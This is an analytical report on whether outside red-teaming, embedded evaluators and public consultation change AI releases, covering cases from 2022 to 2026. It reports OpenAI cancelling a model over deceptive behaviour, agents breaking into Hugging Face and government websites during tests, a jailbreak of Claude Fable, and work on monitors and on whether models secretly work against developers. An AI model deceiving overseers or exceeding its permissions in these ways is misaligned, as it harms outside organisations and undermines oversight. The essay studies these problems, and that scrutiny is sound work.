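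Part of the problem came from an improvement in persistence. Earlier models sometimes gave up on difficult tasks, and GPT-6.1 Astra was more persistent, but a more persistent model may also continue when it ought to stop and ask. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, called this a trade-off and said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* calls the decision a delay, while Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* calls it a cancellation. Engadget also reports that OpenAI will build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, which is the product of the long first stage of training. OpenAI therefore kept the most expensive part of the version it cancelled.

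OpenAI plans to look for the cause of the problems and to use training that rewards the correct behaviour. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford explains in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that this might not be enough, because a model can learn to do better on the tests where a fault appeared and still have the underlying problem. OpenAI would need to show that the improvement also holds elsewhere.

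This is strong evidence that test findings can stop a release, because OpenAI named specific failures and gave up a launch that would have brought the model into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. But the company was also under other pressure. A week earlier, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had accessed government websites without permission. AI executives were also due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. Without that pressure, the same test results might not have stopped the launch.

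Outsiders also can't tell how strict the company's standard was. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, supported the decision but told the Science Media Centre that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Barez wanted a way to find out how the company had reached its decision.

Anthropic reported a delay two months later. In his November essay, Amodei argued that a developer's willingness to hold back a model "when something looks wrong" affects the risk of losing control of it. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as writing that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests. The company had found that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard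 that we believe more capable models require".

Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by six weeks, from November to January. This decision was separate from the hold on releases, which Johnson presents as a six-week pause in releasing the latest model. Scripps News, in a report from CNN, and Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* both describe the two decisions separately. Amodei called the pretraining delay proactive and said that no security incident had prompted it. Only the hold on releases followed from a finding, which concerned the safeguards around the models, and the hold has no fixed end date.

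The finding also did not stop every launch. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026), a sceptical commentary, notes that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay. This is consistent with Amodei's statement that the company had pushed back "some model launches". But a hold on some launches is hard to verify, because the public cannot easily tell when a model it has never heard of is delayed.

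Tech Trenches raises the same objection to the pretraining delay, since only Anthropic knows when it had planned to start. It concedes that there probably was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed it in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. Amodei's account of the hold on releases would be easier to trust if it had similar support.

Some safety delays don't depend on a particular finding. In 2022, Anthropic held back its first Claude model for more internal testing, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* attributes the decision to Amodei's worries about the consequences of release, including a race to build more dangerous systems, and does not mention a failed test. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei saying that Anthropic also held back Mythos for four months. Tech Trenches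 dates that delay to February to June 2026 and reports that Amodei thought Anthropic had probably lost much of a lead of several months because of it. These decisions show that a company will sometimes accept a delay that weakens its competitive position, but not that testers' findings caused the delay.

Holding a model back from the public also doesn't prevent harm inside the company. *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most capable internal models were safe to release. According to Axios, some of the debate was about keeping future models for internal use only. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had also limited its own use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

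### An outside report that forced a suspension

In June 2026, the US government suspended two models that Anthropic had already released, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, by imposing export controls on them. The administration's stated reason was a jailbreak of Fable (a way around its safeguards) that officials had learned about from Amazon. This account comes from *AI #173*, a newsletter issue that the commentator Mowshowitz wrote a week into the suspension. He openly criticized the decision, so his description of the jailbreak report is not neutral.

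Officials first called Amodei, and complained that he did not take the matter seriously enough. He tried to explain why he saw no need to shut the model down. After the suspension, Anthropic sent staff to Washington to negotiate. The government said the model could return once Anthropic had fixed the fault.

Mowshowitz argues that the fault was not new and that Anthropic could not fix it without making Fable much worse at programming. In the demonstration, Fable found software weaknesses that two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could also find easily. He says that writing secure code requires the same knowledge that an attacker would use.

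If he is right, suspending Fable did little to reduce the risk, since attackers could have used the older models instead. The government may have had information he lacked, or may have considered the weakness more dangerous in a more capable model. But a drastic response doesn't show that the finding was serious. A fair assessment would compare what an attacker could do with and without Fable.

The case also shows that an outside finding can lead to a model's shutdown when it reaches someone with power over the developer. Amodei did not think the report justified shutting down Fable, and would apparently have kept it available if the decision had been his.

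### Warnings that changed little

Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed senior executives to warn that the company was not adequately monitoring its newest models during tests. According to a New York Times report reprinted by the Indian newspaper DT Next, executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response.

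The Times had seen messages about the warnings, so its report isn't based only on the employees' memories. Two employees also told the newspaper that staff had raised concerns about testing for months and that the company had dismissed them or acted too slowly. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company took such concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting them, and had slowed some development to strengthen security. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, which it disclosed in the article.

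The employees warned about how OpenAI ran its tests, not about a harmful reply that a tester had obtained. The article also does not establish that better monitoring would have prevented the attack. It does show how a release date can determine a safety decision, since monitoring might have slowed tests that had to finish before the launch.

Outside researchers described a similar reception. In July, the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems. OpenAI's head of information security called it "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security and privacy, reported a fault that could expose a ChatGPT user's entire chat history on a compromised device. The report stalled in the official bounty programme until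 one of the foundation's analysts contacted friends at OpenAI, which then fixed the fault and paid $500.

These were ordinary security faults in OpenAI's systems and products, so they provide little evidence of how the company handles a model's harmful behaviour. Security faults should be easier to handle, yet the foundation's report reached the right engineers only because the analyst knew people there. An equally serious report from someone without those contacts might still not have reached them.

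### Red-teaming as "the last pass"

*Organization Matters* (2025) found that many organisations leave red-teaming until it is expensive to act on the results. The study drew on interviews with 17 people in China, the first two of which were used to refine the questions. Of the other 15 people, six worked for technology companies, five were university researchers, two worked for outside red-teaming firms and two worked on government projects.

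Eleven interviewees described red-teaming that began after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before public release. The researchers call this late testing "the last pass". At that point, the company can still add a filter, but fixing a fault in the basic design may require rebuilding the product, which could delay the launch.

One interviewee had tested an AI system for predicting the weather. His team produced fake disaster reports, which managers at first thought might make entertaining publicity. Then the testers showed that they could interrupt the system's core functions. The defending engineers could not fix this because the weakness was in the system's architecture. Managers were furious and ordered the attacks to stop, and the tester concluded that the managers wanted the defenders to win.

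In this case, the more serious finding met more resistance. If that happens often, a company could act on most findings and still release a product with its worst faults, because those are the hardest to fix.

Another tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Red teams also tended to be smaller and more junior than the engineering teams they were testing. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and in another organisation the whole red team was four part-time interns. Such testers may find it hard to insist on delaying a launch.

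Regulation was of limited help. Some testers only had to check whether a model repeated terms from an official list of several thousand banned words, so they were unlikely to find harms outside the list. An engineer at an online retailer said that regulators were unlikely to single out one company when violations were common. The retailer therefore aimed to be the second least compliant company in the industry, to avoid attention without making its product worse for customers.

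Not every interviewee described resistance. One described tests of an AI system for psychological therapy in which the team arranged for a human counsellor to follow up with users who showed signs of distress. This helped people who took part in the tests, but the interview does not show what the team changed before release.

The study can't show how common these problems are. The researchers found participants through social networks and personal referrals, more than half of the participants had been red-teaming for less than a year, and the managers did not give their side. The results may not apply to large American developers. The study does explain how findings can go unused even when testers are competent. The researchers recommend red-teaming throughout development so that companies learn of serious faults while they can still change the design.

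### The cases compared

The table leaves out the 2022 delay and the four-month delay to Mythos because the accounts of them do not identify a finding that caused either delay.

| Case | Who found the problem | When | What changed | Who reports the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2025 | In-house experts, then OpenAI's monitoring and users | Before and after release | Nothing before release; withdrawn within days | OpenAI |
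| Claude Opus 4, weapons risk, 2025 | Safety evaluators | Before release | Added safeguards | Anthropic, as Obsolete reports |
| Claude Opus 4, early version, 2025 | Apollo Research and Anthropic's staff | Before release | A fix in the released version | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Amazon | After release | Suspended by the US government | The government, according to Mowshowitz |
| Monitoring of OpenAI's tests, 2026 | Two employees | During testing | Nothing, according to the employees | The New York Times, reprinted by DT Next |
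| Exposure of ChatGPT histories, 2026 | Objective-See Foundation | After release | A fix | An analyst at the foundation, in the same article |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI's staff | Before release | Cancelled release of this version | OpenAI, as Rai reports |
| New Anthropic models, 2026 | Anthropic | Before general release | Delay | Amodei, quoted by Johnson |

In all four cases where a finding led to a change before release, the claim that the finding caused the change comes from the developer. The two most costly decisions, the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's hold on new models, each followed the company's own findings. Apollo is the only outside organisation that clearly contributed to a change before release, and Anthropic said it had seen similar problems itself.

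Developers do sometimes act on what outsiders find. Ahmad and colleagues reported that OpenAI strengthened its protection against sexual images after outside testers found a gap in it. Such fixes attract less publicity than a cancelled launch. But none of the cases discussed here shows a developer cancelling or delaying a release solely because an outside tester found something its own staff had missed.

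### What never gets published

Eight cases can't show how often findings lead to changes, because most findings never become public. A company may fix a fault quietly to avoid helping attackers or embarrassing itself. It has even less reason to announce that it knew of a fault and released the product anyway. The public learned that experts had been uneasy about the GPT-4o update only after it visibly failed. The warnings about monitoring became public because employees spoke to reporters.

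A calculation with invented figures shows how misleading the published cases can be. Let *u* be the share of findings that a company acts on, *p* the chance that the public hears of a finding it acted on, and *q* the chance that the public hears of one it ignored. The share of published findings that led to a change is then

published uptake = *u* × *p* ÷ (*u* × *p* + (1 − *u*) × *q*).

Suppose the health chatbot's owner acts on 50 of 100 findings, then publishes 20% of those it acted on and 2% of those it ignored. Readers would see ten findings that were acted on and one that was ignored, an apparent uptake of 91%. If the owner had acted on 90 findings, they would see about 99%. The published record would therefore look almost the same whether the owner ignored half of its findings or a tenth.

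Investigative reporting is biased the other way, because an ignored warning makes a better story. If the public learns of 20% of the findings a company ignored and only 2% of those it acted on, a company that acts on half of its findings appears to act on 9%, and one that acts on 90% appears to act on 47%. Averaging the company's figure with the reporters' wouldn't help, since nobody knows the real values of *p* and *q*.

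System cards do not reliably show how often developers act on outsiders' findings, because the developer chooses what goes into the card. If most of the findings credited to outsiders come with a named change, the developer may have acted on most of what outsiders found, or it may have left out the findings it did not act on. If few do, the developer may still have made repairs that it did not describe.

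The count would also depend on what qualifies as a change. OpenAI's stronger protection against sexual images would count, but not the extra tests it developed after red-teamers found that GPT-4 could encode text. Apollo's warning about Claude Opus 4 would be borderline because Anthropic's own tests had suggested the same problem.

Published documents contain some unflattering findings. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the industry, values Anthropic's and OpenAI's risk reports partly because they often reveal things that embarrass the companies. These disclosures make it less likely that developers hide every failure, but readers still can't tell how many are left out.

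Business Today reports that Anthropic has found and repaired more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which suggests that unpublicised fixes can vastly outnumber the cases that make the news. But the figure doesn't cover the behaviour of the company's models, and without the number of issues left open, we can't calculate the share that were fixed.

To measure how often findings lead to changes, a developer would have to record every valid finding before deciding what to do about it. The record would start with the finding's severity and the version tested, and the developer would later add the decision, the reason for it and the result of any retest. The developer could publish totals for each level of severity, and an embedded evaluator could check them against the full record. Readers could then see whether the developer fixed the most serious faults or mainly the easy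 ones.

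## Do access and independence make outside testing better?

An outside evaluator can check a developer's record of findings only if the developer shares it. Outsiders often work under much tighter limits. They may have only a few days to test, get an unfinished model, or be bound by a contract that restricts what they can publish. The table shows one way each restriction could hide a harm in the health chatbot.

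| What outsiders lack | How a harm could escape them |
|---|---|
| Time | They test short conversations but never reach the fortieth message, where the chatbot forgets that a patient is allergic to penicillin |
| The final model | The company retrains the chatbot after the test, and the new version gets a dose wrong |
| A version without safeguards | A filter blocks every question about poisons, so they cannot tell what the model would reveal to someone who got past the filter |
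| Internal documents | They never learn that nobody reads the alerts about suicidal patients at weekends |
| Legal protection | A researcher who discovers how to read other patients' messages keeps quiet for fear of a lawsuit |
| The right to publish | They report a leak, the company leaves it open, and patients never hear about it |

### Time and the version tested

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given its staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. That could explain some of the reduction, since a program can rerun known tests overnight. Automation saves less time when a tester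 has to follow up an odd reply to find a harm that nobody has thought of.

Extra time helps less if testers have the wrong version. METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), examined GPT-4 before release. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes ARC's warning that it could not reliably judge the launched model's risky abilities without testing the final version and doing its own fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples, and it can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts don't.

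A short visit can also end before researchers get the evidence they need. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Even then, they had too much material to read and gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, saying that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

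Some later projects have lasted much longer. METR spent 11 weeks on one at Anthropic, and OpenAI has agreed to host Apollo Research for four months. But these projects examine how the companies train and supervise their models, so they don't show that testers now get more time with each model before it launches.

Governments can restrict access too. The Trump administration blocked American developers from giving UK AISI early access to their models until it lifted the block on 11 October 2026, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

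### Researchers without a contract

Independent researchers don't need a developer's approval to publish, but they may have to break its terms of service to test its models. In March 2024, more than 200 AI researchers signed an open letter asking for protection. ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks* reports that they feared account bans and legal action if they tested models without explicit approval.

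A year later, *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), the 34-author paper that Longpre and Appel summarise, described the barriers in more detail. Many companies offer only an email address, which gives researchers no proper way to report flaws anonymously or help fix them. Companies that pay bounties for flaws in AI systems often limit them to security flaws, so a researcher who finds a system giving dangerous medical advice may have nowhere to report it.

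The paper's proposed safe harbour would protect only researchers who follow a company's testing rules. This addresses the worry that criminals could claim to be researchers, though the company would still write the rules. The standard report form would record the system, the time, the policy that the flaw breaks and, for harmful outputs, how often they occur, so that companies could tell a persistent fault from a fluke.

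The proposed coordination centre would pass reports of flaws on to developers. When several models share a flaw, publishing it before every developer has repaired it could help attackers. But the centre could struggle to warn everyone affected, because companies often build models into their products without telling the public.

OpenAI's bounty covers hijacked agents as well as ordinary security faults, and already does part of what the paper proposes. But a bounty helps little if reports get stuck, as the Objective-See Foundation's did.

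### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded evaluators accept more restrictions than independent researchers do in exchange for access. When Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September 2026, he named only METR. Anthropic has since added SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and is talking to Hugging Face, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

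Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. At the middle level, they receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. At the highest level, they have similar publication rights and access like an employee's. Only METR has reached this level. Its six staff have company computers, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic's employees can talk to them much as they would to a colleague.

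The six METR evaluators still can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it generally tries to share such details when the risk justifies it. The six also work apart from the rest of METR, including colleagues on other Anthropic projects. This separation protects Anthropic's secrets but means fewer people at METR can check the team's reasoning.

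OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The table summarises both companies' arrangements, using details from CNA, The Indian Express and Mowshowitz. At OpenAI, METR is studying reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for good results.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with access close to an employee's; Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
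| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Limited access; Anthropic must approve publication |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Whether models behave as intended, including under attack | Access and reporting terms still unsettled in October |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Six staff for four months; selected models and records; two public reports |
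| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples and monitoring records from that run; a second assessment awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; selected models; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will publish some lessons |

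OpenAI decides which employees Apollo can interview, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can publish what an employee reveals only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been off for a month, and no record survived, OpenAI could keep this out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could then tell readers only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions.

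Mowshowitz points out that the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that none of them will check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. Amodei had listed that check among the evaluators' main tasks. OpenAI has described the agreements as a first phase and said further assessments will follow.

None of these arrangements, as the companies have described them, lets an evaluator block a release. An evaluator who found a serious danger would have to either persuade the company to act or warn the public, so publication rights matter. As late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people cited in a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve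 whole reports.

### What METR learned about Anthropic's pace

METR published a report in November on how fast Anthropic was improving its models and how much AI was contributing. The pace matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to find and fix each model's faults. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the work began before the embedded programme and is separate from it (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

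Between 12 August and 29 October, METR interviewed staff and studied internal data on training, computing and unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the data covered three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but called that share very uncertain.

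Access made a modest difference to METR's main estimate. Using Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The gap is small compared with the margin of error. But Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could have argued that there had been a single jump and otherwise no change in pace.

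METR also read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration". It could not have made that comparison with only the public version. Such reviews can lead a company to correct what it publishes. After reviewing part of the February risk report, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public text in line with its updated review.

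Readers could check far less than METR could. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For example, METR saw no convincing sign of a major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible obstacles. Readers had good reason to want that analysis, because METR's own view had changed during the assessment.

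McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. Both reasons may be true, but readers can't judge how much of the redacted evidence would have been dangerous to publish and how much was only valuable to competitors.

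Companies don't always redact so much. Early in 2026, METR studied the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and saw each company's most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to the conclusions. The later investigation was about how Anthropic was making progress, which its competitors would most like to know. Deeper access may therefore leave the evaluator better informed but make the report harder for readers to check.

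### Size, dependence and verification

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the METR team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents while also trying to design its own tests. He added that large banks get rotating teams of resident examiners with decades of practice.

Small teams can find serious problems if they choose a narrow target. METR reports that one employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported similar results from OpenAI, where one METR employee and one from Redwood also spent three weeks. Testers with only the finished products could hardly have examined these systems. But Krell's objection still applies to everything the teams didn't have time to examine.

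METR takes no cash from developers, so money is probably not the main way it depends on them. It relies on donations, and in August it announced that it had received commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months. Goodfire has a closer commercial connection to OpenAI, the company it is assessing. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

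Access can influence a report even when the developer doesn't demand any changes. METR and Redwood said they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had affected their judgement when drafting, editing and redacting the Hugging Face report. They also changed its structure and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but they stood by the findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Because they disclosed this pressure, readers can take it into account, but they can't tell how much it changed the report.

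Employees may also be reluctant to speak. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with the Hugging Face report, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. He argues that the dismissals, even if justified, could discourage others from talking to evaluators. More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter calling for protection from retaliation, broad access and independent control of findings.

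Evaluators still have difficulty knowing whether a developer has shown them everything relevant. At OpenAI, the researchers noticed the missing transcripts and eventually got a fuller set, but evaluators can't notice every gap. METR's team at Anthropic is better placed because it can search internal tools itself instead of waiting for the company to select material. Apollo's arrangement at OpenAI offers less protection because it covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data merely because it looks bad.

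### Separating access from independence

METR's work at Anthropic shows that more access can change an evaluator's answer, but not that METR's independence improved it, because Anthropic's own analysts might have reached the same answer from the same data. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR's independence may have mattered more for what the public heard, since Anthropic had understated the acceleration in its own risk report.

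In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models. Each used its own safety tests and relaxed some of the safeguards around its own models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that Anthropic saw worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially when users sought help with misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude 4 models did less well on tests of whether users could bypass their trained safeguards. A competitor has less reason than the developer to overlook such faults. But the two companies used different tests, so any difference between a competitor's results and the developer's own could come from the tests rather than from independence.

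None of these exercises compared a more independent team with a less independent one given the same model, access and time, so the evidence that access helps is stronger than the evidence that independence does. Independent evaluators are still worth having because a developer may find a fault and not disclose it.

### When a test causes harm

Tests of AI models' hacking ability have already affected outside organisations. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. Anthropic announced in a post on 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations. The halt reduced the danger to other organisations, but it also removed an outside check on the models' hacking abilities.

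In October, about 400 scientists called on developers to first test advanced models on systems with no connection to outside networks. They also wanted an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who did not sign, argues that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and not a threat to humanity's survival. Better isolation would help whichever view is right, but it makes tests less realistic for agents that normally work with live websites and other people's software.

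Attackers can also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and had later probed its publicly accessible systems for weaknesses. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator with employee-level access at several developers would be a more valuable target, and a theft from it could expose them all.

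## What consultation finds and changes

An embedded evaluator can read the health chatbot's monitoring records but may never learn that patients use it at night because they can't get an appointment. Consultation is supposed to supply that kind of knowledge. As with testing, whether consultation reveals harms that developers missed is a separate question from whether it changes the system.

### Harms named by the public

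In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked 295 people in the United States what AI could do and what could go wrong. They recruited participants through Prolific, aiming for equal numbers from five ethnic groups and two age groups. Participants read about two fictional systems, one similar to the chatbots of the time and one that might exist in five to ten years. They listed tasks for each and chose the task that AI would change most. Then they described the harm that misuse or poor performance could cause in that task, and what would happen if nobody ever used AI for it.

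Three of the researchers sorted about a quarter of the answers into types of harm, and GPT-4 applied their categories to the rest. When participants thought about misuse, 35.3% named social or psychological harms (such as manipulation, misinformation and damage to mental health) and 32.5% named economic harms. When they thought about poor performance, they most often named economic harm (33.6%) and physical harm (29.8%).

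Mun and colleagues report "some overlap" between these answers and a list that Solaiman and colleagues had drawn up with experts in 2023, but they give no percentage. Participants added distrust of AI, distrust of institutions such as the medical profession, and stalled progress. They seldom mentioned two topics the experts had discussed, the work of people who label data and environmental costs, and environmental harm came up in fewer than 2% of answers.

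Some of the additions may be more detailed versions of harms already on the experts' list. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) summarise that list in *Anticipating Impacts*. One of the list's headings, "trustworthiness and autonomy", could cover distrust of institutions. They also note that civil society representatives took part in the workshops that produced it, so the list wasn't purely technical to begin with.

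Consulting a small group can also miss less common concerns. Only 5% to 6% of participants mentioned distrust of institutions. If a company put the same question to 20 people, there would be about a one-in-three chance that none of them would mention it.

The survey also showed that people consider the harm of not building an AI application when they decide whether it is acceptable. Each participant had chosen an application, and 83% ultimately thought that developers should build it. The best predictor of that opinion was how much harm they expected if nobody built it, which mattered more than the harm they expected from building it. A company that asks patients only about the chatbot's dangers would not learn what harm they expect from going without it.

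Kieslich and colleagues compared three groups of European Union residents: 52 news consumers, 52 content creators such as journalists and copywriters, and 52 technology workers. Each participant wrote a short story, set five years in the future, in which generative AI harmed the news. The researchers discarded stories that were off topic or looked machine-written, which left 119 of the 156. The table lists some of the harms and the groups whose stories contained them.

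| Harm | News consumers | Content creators | Technology workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job losses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inaccurate news | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Addiction | Yes | Yes | No |
| Clickbait | No | Yes | Yes |
| Harm to mental health | Yes | No | No |
| Copyright problems | Yes | No | No |
| Confusion of journalism with advertising | No | Yes | No |
| Hacking | No | No | Yes |
| Poor cybersecurity | Yes | No | No |

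The results suggest that a developer who consulted only technology workers would hear less about addiction and mental health. But the differences depend partly on how the researchers categorized the harms. They recorded hacking for technology workers and cybersecurity for consumers, although the two are closely related. Each person also wrote only one story, so leaving out a harm doesn't mean the writer was unaware of it. Journalists and copywriters have probably thought about copyright, for example. But even if one content creator in 30 would choose to write about it, there is about a 25% chance that none of the 41 remaining stories would mention it.

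Asking more people brings diminishing returns. *Crowdsourcing Impacts* (2022), which had crowdworkers predict the effects of decision-making algorithms, found that the number of different impacts they predicted began to level off as more people took part. *My Future with My Chatbot* (2024), a study based on stories, found that the effects people expected varied with their social background and attitude to AI. A company that keeps hearing the same concerns may therefore learn more by inviting people with different backgrounds or attitudes than by inviting more of the same kind.

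Some harms are hard for anyone outside a company to see. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 960 people in the United States about a fictional chatbot called Waso. Its 24 scenarios, many taken from real incidents, illustrated 12 types of failure. In one, a user asks for fun places to visit and gets a stranger's name, email address and phone number. In another, Waso reproduces long extracts from a paywalled news article.

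Participants were widely aware of failures that show up in a chatbot's replies, such as invented facts, but often unaware of failures that begin with decisions about design and release, such as how a developer collects and uses data. Patients would probably notice if the health chatbot got a dose wrong, but many might not think to ask whether the company trained it on their messages. The company would have to tell them about this before it could get their views on it.

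The experts in this study could also be wrong. Li and colleagues asked eight of them to check which failure each scenario illustrated, and because of their answers moved two scenarios to another category and recorded other plausible answers for four more.

A better test of foresight would compare people's predictions with harms that later occurred. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) did something similar for professionals. It collected the risks that developers had listed in nearly half a million model cards, the information sheets published with AI models. It then compared these risks, along with those listed by researchers, with harms reported in the news. It found important gaps and recommends involving users, affected communities and specialists in fields such as healthcare. This is reasonable, but the comparison doesn't show that these people would have filled the gaps. To find out,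 a company could record patients' predictions before launching the chatbot and compare them with a year of complaints.

The surveys by Mun, Kieslich, Li and their colleagues all concerned fictional systems or future uses. They can show that the public mentions harms missing from an expert's list, but there was no developer's list to check for the same harms. The surveys support consulting a wide range of people when a developer is deciding what to look for, but they don't show how many findings a consultation on a real product would add.

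### Votes and surveys on a model's rules

Anthropic trains its models partly with a constitution, a list of principles that a model uses to judge and improve its own replies. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, made such a constitution from statements that about 1,000 American adults had voted on. They selected statements based on the votes, grouped and rewrote them by hand, and trained a model on them. The control was a model trained on a constitution that Anthropic had written.

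The public model showed less social bias than the control and did about as well on language and mathematics. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a paper comparing AI training with legal reasoning, takes the model's "equivalent, or even superior, performance" as a sign that more democratic training is possible. The experiment shows at least that rules chosen by the public need not make a model less useful.

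It is harder to tell what any particular vote achieved. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write constitutions, notes that nobody had yet studied how closely a model trained on a constitution follows a specific principle. Suppose voters add a rule that a chatbot should protect people's privacy. A good overall score doesn't show whether the model now protects privacy better, or whether the improvement came from another rule or from the researchers' rewording. Training an experimental model on the voters' rules also doesn't mean that a model the public uses has changed.

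*Alignment as Jurisprudence* also objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. In a vote on the health chatbot, patients fluent in the main language might reject a rule requiring it to always use simple words. The few who need that rule would be outvoted, although they are more likely to misunderstand a dose.

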